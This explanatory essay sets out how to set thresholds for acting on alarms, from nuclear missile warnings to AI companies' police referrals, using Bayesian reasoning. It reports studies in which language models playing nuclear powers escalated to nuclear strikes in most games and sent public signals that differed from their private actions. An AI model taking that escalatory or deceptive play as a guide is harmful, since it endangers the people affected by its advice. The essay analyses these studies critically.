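In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three. Nine games could run to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

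Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three options, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

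Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. At least one side reached 450 on the scale, the level of a limited nuclear strike, in 95% of games too. The matching percentages have caused confusion. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signals in its headline but quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear strikes. Nuclear weapons may have been used in fewer than 95% of games, because two of the options above 450 are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

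| Model | Reached nuclear signaling | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

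The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One scenario told the models that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different play from each model, so the prompts did not dictate the result. This explains the differences between models well, but prompts and rules that all three shared could still have raised the overall level of escalation. The wording of a scenario clearly affected GPT-5.2's play. It reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

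The models often described one another perceptively, as when Claude noted that GPT-5.2 repeatedly backed down from its own threats. Claude's forecasts still missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points 66% of the time, but that is a loose standard because all eleven conventional options, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, lie between 3 and 100. A forecast of 50 (border incursions) is therefore within 50 points of any of them.

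The worst forecasts came in games with deadlines. In one, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. These forecasts failed because the opponent broke with its past behavior, as any state launching a first nuclear attack would. The models also named only a single action, with high, medium or low confidence, while a plausibility check needs a probability for each option.

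### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions. In an escalation question, the model chooses what a real, named nuclear-armed state should do, and the options are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They varied the state and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts across four areas of nuclear policy. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

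Of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike added at most about 8 percentage points.

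Jensen and colleagues don't describe the differences between states as bias, because some may reflect real doctrine. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But they asked the models for recommendations, not predictions, so a model could advise North Korea against a strike and still rate one as fairly likely.

In tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a serious defect in an adviser, but a simulated adversary should vary, since an analyst would turn its runs into probabilities. However, the variation may not match that of a real government, and it depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues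 had no correct answers or expert responses to compare the models' answers with.

Nuclear use appeared in under 2% of answers but in 95% of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. Counting by game therefore explains much of the gap, and differences in models, rules and prompts could explain the rest.

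### How an aggressive simulation makes false alarms look real

In the earlier example, the true chance of attack during a 30-day crisis was 2%, and about 19% of alarms were real. If an operator instead sets the prior using a simulated adversary that attacks in 20% of its runs, the operator expects 198 real alarms and 82 false ones over 1,000 such crises, and so believes that 71% of alarms are real. An operator who took Payne's 95% as the chance of attack would believe that 92% are real.

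The simulation can also mislead the operator about the form of an attack. Of the 20 games that reached 450 or above, 17 stopped short of all-out war, so limited strikes would look like the usual form of attack. If small strikes from land made up 85% of attacks instead of 1%, the handful of missiles in the first table would multiply the odds of a real attack by about 1.7 instead of dividing them by 17. With both errors, the operator would put the chance of a real attack at 80%, when the correct figure is 1.4%. The 85% does not carry over directly to a homeland warning system, because much of the nuclear use in Payne's games took place on a battlefield.

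A simulated adversary that is too peaceful causes the opposite error. Claude never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, so an operator who used its rate of nuclear use as the chance of attack would have a prior of zero.

Winning the games is not evidence that a model can avoid these errors. Claude won every game without a deadline against the other two models, mostly by signaling modest steps and then taking larger ones. But its opponents were language models, the rules rewarded escalation, and it did not have to state how often an opponent would do something rare. People may play differently. Payne cites a simulated US–China crisis in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models more aggressive than national security experts and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* likewise disclaims any direct match between how language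 models and states behave.

### What forecasting tournaments measure

Forecasting tournaments are a better test of calibration, because their questions concern the real world and have answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete (*Tetlock Among the Machines*).

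These results make AI forecasts of elections or company filings worth taking seriously, but they hardly test probabilities near zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. This worsens the forecaster's Brier score, the squared error used earlier, by only 0.0001 per question, far less than the errors on ordinary questions. By the rule of three, showing that events a bot rates at 1 in 10,000 happen less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 such questions, with none of the events occurring. Tournaments ask a few hundred questions a season, mostly about things that could reasonably go either way.

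The plausibility check also involves a conditional question about what an attack would look like if this country attacked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought that models were improving but still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

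Simulated worlds allow a direct test of how well models forecast rare events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer games and replayed each one 1,000 times from the same point to count how often an event happened. They gave 24 models 940 questions about events in a city-building game, each with at most a 5% chance of happening. Their true average chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In a strategy game, the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%.

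Some of that excess arises because the events were chosen for being rare, which makes an uncertain forecaster's estimates look too high. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and the more capable models overestimated less. Still, if a model overestimated a rare form of attack threefold, a false alarm resembling that attack would look about three times as credible. The benchmark cannot measure much smaller probabilities, because an event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a chance of up to 0.3%.

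Lee and colleagues also told models a fact about the strategy game's future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. The amount matters as much as the direction to an officer deciding whether a strange pattern divides the odds by 4 or by 17.

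### Would AI have accepted the 1983 alarm?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* considers what AI with the power to launch nuclear weapons might have done in three Cold War crises. It suggests that in 1983, a system trained on the doctrine of the day would probably have misread the false warning of five missiles, perhaps as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, had to improvise and relied more on instinct than on protocol.

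The satellite system's software supports this argument, since it was an algorithm built on its designers' understanding and it gave the alarm its highest rating. The doctrine supports it less clearly, because officers had learned that an American attack would be massive, and a model trained on their briefings might have dismissed a warning of five missiles for the same reason Petrov did. Brookings also concedes that a very good AI might have advised restraint, perhaps better than some people would.

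The model's estimate of the satellites' reliability would have mattered more than its view of the Americans. If the satellites gave one false alarm a year, the lone alarm had a 1% chance of being real before considering the number of missiles. If the model had interpreted "highest" reliability as one false alarm in a thousand years, that chance would have started at 91%. Even with an accurate picture of American war plans, dividing the odds by 17 would have left a 37% chance.

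Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would offer officers compelling evidence that an alarm was false. It would learn from past false alerts and check an alarm from several perspectives besides the technical one. Sankaran points out that people have often had to judge alarms without good evidence. In November 1983, the US general Leonard Perroots advised against raising readiness in response to Soviet alerts, and a later official review called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision".

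A classifier may be able to find strong evidence of a fault without predicting what the enemy would do. Suppose the sun, a satellite and a missile base line up closely enough to cause glare for ten hours a year, and half of all false alarms occur in those hours. Only about 0.1% of real attacks would fall in the same hours, unless the attacker chose the time deliberately. If an alarm came during those hours, its timing would divide the odds of an attack by about 440, lowering a 1% probability to about 1 in 43,000. An algorithm could compute the hours in advance.

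In 1983, though, nobody knew about the glare, so no log of earlier false alarms would have contained it. An algorithm trained only on false alarms would also most easily learn to call every alarm false. Sankaran's algorithm would therefore need examples of real attacks too, which could only come from simulations like those above.

### A test that could separate the two positions

The famous false alarms would make a poor test, because current language models were trained on accounts of how they ended. Testers could instead build a fictional warning system with satellites, radars, hidden faults and an enemy, much as Lee and colleagues used computer games. Military planners, rather than a language model, would write the attacks, including small strikes, accidents and strikes that imitate faults. Some faults would copy known ones, such as glare, bad chips and stray test data, and others would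 be new to every participant.

Four advisers would judge the same alarms:

- a language model that has only the fictional country's doctrine and procedures
- the same model with a log of earlier false alarms and drills
- a simple calculation from the base rate and the sensors' error rates, with no prediction of the enemy
- experienced warning officers

Each would state the probability of an attack. Before seeing any alarms, the models would also assign a probability to every form of attack. If Brookings is right, the model with only doctrine will accept many false alarms that the officers reject. If Sankaran is right, the log will help the model reject more false alarms, including those from new faults, without rejecting more real attacks. If the simple calculation does as well as both models, predicting the adversary has not improved the results.

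Half the cases should be real attacks, so that no adviser can succeed by calling everything false. The advisers would know the fictional country's much lower base rate of attacks, and the testers would use the results to calculate likelihood ratios. Suppose the model with the log rejects 240 of 300 false alarms and 6 of 300 real attacks. Its rejection divides the odds of an attack by 40. With only six missed attacks, the true miss rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the divisor could be from 19 to 110. If the model with only doctrine rejects 60 false alarms and also rejects 6 real attacks, its rejection divides the odds by 10.

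Such a test would still measure how well a model predicts what the planners imagine. Conventional missile attacks between real states offer a partial check. Before any attack, a model could forecast how many missiles a country would fire if it attacked, from where and at what targets, and researchers could score those forecasts against each later attack. It would take about 150 attacks, none of them in a form the model rated below 2%, to show that such forms are really that rare. Even then, a government that has fired conventional missiles many times may plan a nuclear strike quite differently.

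## Choosing how likely a threat must be before anyone is told

The checks described so far change the probability that an alarm is real. The right response to a given probability depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would cause.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Write p for the posterior and C_false for the harm of acting when there is no threat. Write C_miss for the harm that acting would have prevented if the threat is real. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

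p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. An operator who acts on cases at that probability will be wrong 99 times out of 100, but will do no more harm on average than one who ignores them. At any higher probability, acting does less harm than ignoring the case. A 50% threshold is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

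C_miss covers only the harm that this action would prevent, so it is easy to overstate. If an attack would kill 100 people and a warning would save 10 of them, C_miss for the warning is 10 lives.

An officer who is unsure of the posterior probability p can use the average of its plausible values, because the expected loss from each choice is linear in p. The four priors compared earlier put the chance that a lone missile alarm is real between 0.02% and 4.1%. If the officer gave each prior equal weight, the value to use would be about 1.6%.

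### One probability, several responses

An officer can respond to the same alarm in several ways, and each has its own threshold. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Response to a missile alarm | Harm of a miss divided by harm of a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the other sensors | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| Wake an off-duty analyst | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Start the bombers' engines | 1,000 | 0.1% |
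| Send the bombers into the air | 50 | 2% |
| Launch missiles | 1/99 | 99% |

A lone alarm with a 1% chance of being real justifies the first three responses but not the last two. If an independent radar raises the probability to 90%, the bombers should take off, but a launch would still be wrong.

The threshold for launching is so high because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. A defender that waited during a real attack would lose the missiles destroyed on the ground, but its submarines could still retaliate. A government that expected to lose all its forces in a first strike would consider waiting far more harmful and accept a lower threshold, which is one reason vulnerable forces are dangerous.

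Raising the probability that a threat is real from 1% to 99% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9,800. A second check can't provide evidence that strong if the causes of the first check's false alarms also trigger the second check more than about 1 time in 10,000.

A system with only one alarm must use the same threshold for every response. If designers set the threshold low enough to prompt a sensor check, the same signal reaches the people who decide on a launch. If they set it at 99%, the sensor check comes too late to help. Graded responses, each with its own threshold, avoid this problem, provided that no response automatically triggers the next. In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the Pentagon had called a conference, without any new evidence of an attack. Officers should compare the latest posterior with the threshold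 for each response. They should also revise the thresholds in a crisis, when an enemy who sees bombers preparing to fly may take it as a sign of attack.

### Warning or waiting before Pearl Harbor

The simple formula compares acting now with never acting. An analyst can also wait for more evidence, at the risk of warning too late. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model that choice. In each period, their analyst uses the latest signals to update the probabilities of where a crisis stands, then projects how soon an attack could come. The analyst then calculates the expected cost of issuing an alert now and at every later time:

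expected cost = cost of the alert + P(attack comes before the response is ready) × cost of being unprepared

The model discounts both costs if they come later. If alerting now has the lowest expected cost, the analyst alerts. Otherwise, the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on December 7, 1941. US naval intelligence had last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers on November 26 and believed the ships were in home waters. Using American documents of the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell set the model's starting probabilities at 85.5% that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% that it was Oahu.

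The carriers then fell silent, and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that they were still at home. In the model, silence doesn't favor home waters over the open Pacific, because it is 80% likely if the carriers are in either place. It is only 20% likely if they are near China or the Mandate islands, which Japan held in the central Pacific, and 50% likely near any possible target. Each silent half-day therefore made it less likely that the carriers were near Manila and more likely that they were on the long route to Oahu.

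Even so, the model's chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days had reached only 2.5% by December 6. The model still produced an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the chance was too small to see on the graph of its projections, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an attack on an unprepared Oahu would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert. That assumption puts the simple formula's threshold at 1 in 100,000. They also assumed that the response needed two days, so an alert on December 2 would have come in time.

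The model's assumption that war was certain to come eventually pushed it further toward warning, because an alert could be premature but never false. Delaying an alert by a day saves about 1.5% of its cost, the estimated rate at which delay helped American preparations. An analyst who doesn't know that an attack is coming would need a higher probability to justify the same alert.

The weakest part of the model is how it weighs the loss of the fleet against the training missed by sending it to sea. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed the two, so they used their own judgment and call the results illustrative. If an alert had done a hundredth as much harm as the loss, the simple formula's threshold would have been 1%. On December 5, the last day a two-day response could have worked, the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was half a percent, so the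 formula would not have justified an alert.

Their cost ratio would also be hard to adopt as a standing rule. If each alert protected the fleet for two days, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would justify keeping the fleet at sea permanently whenever the chance of a surprise attack exceeded about 0.2% a year.

The analysts could not have used the model to discover that they were wrong to favor Manila, because it takes its priors from the user. It also covers only attacks that somebody has already imagined. Its strongest lesson is that an analyst who reports only the most likely target leaves out an unlikely one that might deserve a response. Admiral Stark, the chief of naval operations, could have weighed a half-percent chance of losing the fleet only if somebody had given him the figure.

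### Fast warnings and certain ones

The US military uses different warning standards for different missiles. Strategic warning alerts national leaders to an attack on North America. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyzed requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, because there is "little room for error". Theater warning alerts troops in a region to shorter-range missiles, which may arrive within minutes. For these, commanders adopted a doctrine called "assured" warning, which prioritizes the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result.

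The cost formula supports a lower threshold for theater warnings than for strategic ones. Suppose a false theater warning sends 1,000 people to shelter for half an hour, a loss of 500 hours. Suppose also that sheltering from a real missile would save ten lives, each valued only at 80,000 hours of work. The threshold is then 500 divided by 800,500, or about 1 in 1,600, and valuing a life at more than its working hours would lower it further. A false strategic warning could do far more harm because it could contribute to a nuclear launch.

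Theater and strategic warning also trade off speed and accuracy differently. A theater warning goes out early with an estimated time and place of impact, and operators refine it as more data arrive. Strategic warning may become slower as war damages the system, but the instruction still requires it to be accurate.

Hayes describes this as a policy choice to save forces in the region while preserving nuclear stability. It works only if people use each report solely for the response its standard suits. A short-range missile can carry a nuclear warhead, so a theater report may also interest national leaders, who could receive it before anyone has corrected it. Under the instruction, Strategic Command also assesses an attack when a regional command can't, so the same officers might have to apply both standards. A report meant to send soldiers to shelter should therefore include how uncertain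 it is if it is passed on to anyone else.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports 27 injured, though other counts differ. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

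OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. News reports word the standard differently. The Republic, an American newspaper, describes it as an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan". A standard with "or" is easier to meet than one with "and" because only one condition must hold, and a standard based on risk can cover someone who has not written down a plan.

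Any of these versions is probably far stricter than the threshold the cost formula gives for a single case. Suppose a report to the police has a 50% chance of stopping a shooting that would kill eight people, so C_miss is four lives. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, C_miss is 1,920 months of life. If a wrongful report harms its subject as much as losing one month of life, the threshold is about 1 in 1,900.

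That calculation counts only the attacker, the victims and the wrongly reported user. If one in 100,000 of 500 million users reached a 1 in 1,900 probability of being a real attacker, OpenAI would send the police 5,000 reports, of which two or three would concern a real attacker. The police could not investigate each report as carefully, so each would prevent less harm. People with violent thoughts might also stop describing them to a chatbot that could steer them toward help. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the public anger at an earlier announcement that reviewers might contact the police. These effects justify a threshold above 1 in 1,900, but nobody has published an estimate of how far above.

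OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote, after consulting mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can report a risk of imminent violence. The change is sensible because a person may plan an attack without telling a chatbot the details. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria, but staff who reread that account knew what the user had later done. A fairer test would have reviewers judge it among similar accounts whose owners committed no violence, without knowing which was which.

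OpenAI now has more responses available short of calling the police. According to its April 2026 description, automated flags go to trained reviewers, who can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI reports a case to the police only when the risk is imminent and credible. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under changes OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation that fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

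Some of the new limits apply without any alarm. ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks, and will withhold practical weapons information even from teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. This is equivalent to setting a threshold near zero in the cost formula, which is reasonable only if the withheld answers are worth little to harmless users.

Banning a user removes most of a company's chance to learn more about the threat, because it ends the conversations in which further signs might appear. OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the police released the name. When a case is serious enough for a ban but not for a police report, the company therefore has less reason to wait for more evidence before reporting it.

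### Two hundred referrals without outcomes

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. As Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, the post doesn't break the referrals down by outcome or place, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals.

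The PPV of 200 referrals would be 1% if 2 of them concerned real threats and 50% if 100 did. We can't calculate either PPV or sensitivity from the published total, because it doesn't show how many referrals concerned real threats or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

Even police who followed every case would have trouble counting the real threats, because they would see no attack whether the referral had stopped one or the person was never going to attack. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as a weapon, a written plan or a confession. A harmless person may own a gun, and a dangerous one may have written nothing down, so the resulting PPV would still be an estimate.

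OpenAI says in its post that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports. Rijo (2026) followed up both reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. An investigator would need those replies to tell whether a violent message was a plan or part of a story. The referral may have saved the child or led to an innocent man being held.

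Three referrals by Anthropic are equally hard to classify. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one, in which a San Francisco user told Claude, the company's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. He later said he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. In another, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she faces a second-degree felony charge.

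The third case is the closest to a clear false alarm. On November 24, a man in South Korea threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Anthropic told the FBI, and on December 2 Korean officers visited his home with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives and concluded there was no concrete risk. He told them he had cursed at the AI as a joke because its answers annoyed him.

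Whether these referrals were wrong depends on what they were meant to detect. All three users apparently wrote a threat, which can itself be a crime, so the referrals were correct if the aim was to detect threats. If the aim was to detect planned attacks, at least the Korean one was probably wrong. A company that reports its PPV should state which event it is counting, because the same referrals could give a PPV near 100% for threats and near zero for planned attacks.

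A standard that requires an imminent threat also doesn't suit a slow reporting process. Anthropic told the San Francisco police on a Tuesday about messages from the previous Friday, and the Korean police visit came eight days after the threat. If an attack had been imminent, both responses could have come too late. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's terms, a company whose reports take four days to reach an officer has to warn four days earlier, when the evidence is weaker and the probability lower.

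Police could report back on a random sample of referrals. If they checked 60 and found no evidence of a planned attack in any of them, the rule of three would put the PPV, the share of referrals that involve a real threat, below 5% with 95% confidence. Estimating sensitivity would also require following some of the users the company flagged but didn't report. OpenAI promises a safety report in early 2027, with updates every six months, and says it will include relevant data, but it has not committed to publishing outcomes.

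### The old threshold after one miss

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that OpenAI's old procedure could miss a future killer. The automated system flagged the account, so lowering its threshold would not have helped. The failure came when people decided what to do with the flag.

Whether the old standard was too strict overall depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI also left unreported. This case alone can't settle that, because any standard short of reporting everyone will miss somebody. On the illustrative figures above, reporting all the similar accounts would have been worthwhile if there were 100, since about 1% of them belonged to a killer. If there were 100,000, the rate was 1 in 100,000, and reporting them all would have done more harm than good.

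OpenAI has not published that number, and even if it were known, the margin of error would be wide. A single observed event is statistically compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. With 1,000 similar accounts, the true rate could be between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, and the threshold of 1 in 1,900 is well inside that range. The case also does not establish that a referral would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they could legally have done about it.

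In a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the plaintiff claims that OpenAI's tools flagged a user's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that OpenAI restored it after a human review. Police later arrested the man on charges that included bomb threats. If the claim is true, human review failed there too. But both cases came to light because harm followed, and cases in which reviewers rightly dismissed a flag don't make the news.

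OpenAI's own files could support a better test. Reviewers could apply the new criteria to accounts that the company banned before the criteria changed, without knowing what the owners did next. OpenAI never told the police about the accounts that only the new criteria would report, so their owners' later criminal records would indicate how often such people attack when the only intervention is a ban. Matching accounts to those records would require police cooperation and strong privacy protections, and some users would be impossible to identify. With several thousand such accounts, though, the results could distinguish an attack rate of 1 in 100 from one in many thousands, and that difference determines whether the looser criteria justify their false alarms.

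## What an alarm report should say and how people respond to it

A threshold helps only if the person applying it receives a probability or enough information to work one out, and many alarms provide neither. In the missile example, with a 1% yearly chance of attack and one false alarm a year, an operator could report a lone satellite alarm in four ways.

| Output | What the recipient reads | Who supplies the prior |
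|---|---|---|
| Bare alarm | Missile launch detected | The recipient, if anyone thinks of it |
| Posterior probability | 1% chance that an attack is under way | The operator |
| Likelihood ratio | This signal is 52,000 times as likely in ten minutes with an attack as in ten minutes without one | The recipient |
| Count | About 1 in 100 alarms like this is real | The operator, or a record of past alarms |

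### The case for each output

A bare alarm is the fastest to send and the hardest to misread. It works well when there is one sensible response that takes little effort, as with a smoke alarm. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction uses something close to it for theater warning. In the voice format that Hayes quotes, the operator gives a call sign, asks listeners to stand by, and then says whether there was a single launch or multiple launches, which country is nearest and, where commanders require it, which areas are at risk. Soldiers deciding whether to take shelter need little else. But a national leader choosing among several responses needs to know how reliable the alarm is, and will guess if nobody supplies a figure.

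A leader can compare a posterior directly with the threshold for each response. But the posterior combines the sensor's evidence with someone's prior estimate of the threat. A leader with new intelligence can't replace that prior without knowing what it was, and may count the intelligence twice if the prior already included it.

A likelihood ratio keeps the sensor evidence separate from the prior. Sensor crews know how often their equipment fails, and intelligence staff know more about the enemy, so each group reports what it knows. The recipient then has to multiply the ratio by the prior odds, possibly within minutes, and must remember to use the odds for a ten-minute period instead of a year.

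A count is the easiest to picture, and a breast screening program can take one from its records. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, for example, about 30 of every 100 women recalled had cancer. A count from past nuclear attack alarms would not help, because none has been real and a leader who read "0 of the last 1,000" might ignore the next one. Restating the posterior as "1 in 100" sounds like a record of past alarms, although it rests on an assumed prior. The report should therefore include the assumption, as in "if the yearly chance of attack is 1%, about 1 in 100 such alarms would be real."

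Operators may also use words instead of numbers, but people interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, while his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now tie such words to numbers in their Analytic Standards, a directive that the Federation of American Scientists dates to January 2, 2015. Its lowest phrase, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. The lone missile alarm's probability is at the bottom of that scale, and no phrase covers an alarm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, though the two alarms justify different responses.

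### How well people use probabilities and counts

Most experiments on these formats ask people to calculate a posterior probability from its parts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students 15 such problems. The students used Bayes' rule in 16% of their answers when the problems gave percentages, and in 46% when they gave counts, such as 8 of 10 sick women and 95 of 990 healthy women testing positive. A later meta-analysis of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found lower averages, about 4% for percentages and 24% for counts.

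Training helps more than format alone. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) gave 160 gynecologists the figures needed to work out what share of women with a positive mammogram have cancer, and asked them to choose from four answers. Before training, 21% chose correctly, slightly worse than guessing. After a lesson in converting the percentages to counts, 87% did.

These results support using counts for whoever has to do the arithmetic, which is mainly the person writing the report. The recipient has to act sensibly on a figure that someone else has worked out. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied a task closer to the recipient's in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt turned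 out to be unnecessary. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

Freezing nights were common enough in that game for players to learn how much to rely on a stated probability. A warning officer will never get such practice with nuclear attacks, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that missile reports should include a posterior probability.

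For court risk tools, Pollanen proposes a label that combines a posterior probability with a count. The label would state that a "High Violence Risk" flag does not mean the defendant will be violent, that the flag is "correct approximately 1 in 9 times", and that courts would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offense. It would add that 11% is well below "more likely than not". Pollanen also recommends reporting the likelihood ratio and PPV at the threshold in use, separately for each demographic group, instead of the AUC alone. When fewer than 20% of flags are correct, courts should not use the flags to support high-confidence decisions to detain.

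The count of people detained is the best part of this label because it gives the consequences of acting in the units judges work with. The 1 in 9 figure assumes a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%. At a base rate of 5% it would be 1 in 6, so each court would need to print its own figure. Pollanen does not test whether judges would decide differently after reading the label, but an experiment could.

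### The debate in forensic science

Forensic scientists have argued about the same choice for decades. A laboratory that matches a suspect's DNA to a crime scene can measure how rare the profile is, but it has no information about the suspect's alibi or motive, which belong in the prior. European forensic institutes therefore recommended in 2015 that experts report a likelihood ratio and leave the probability of guilt to the court. This also protects against the prosecutor's fallacy of treating a 1 in 10,000 chance that an innocent person would match as a 1 in 10,000 chance that the suspect is innocent. A warning officer would make the same mistake by reasoning that an alarm must be real because a false alarm has only a 1 in 52,560 chance of occurring in any ten minutes.

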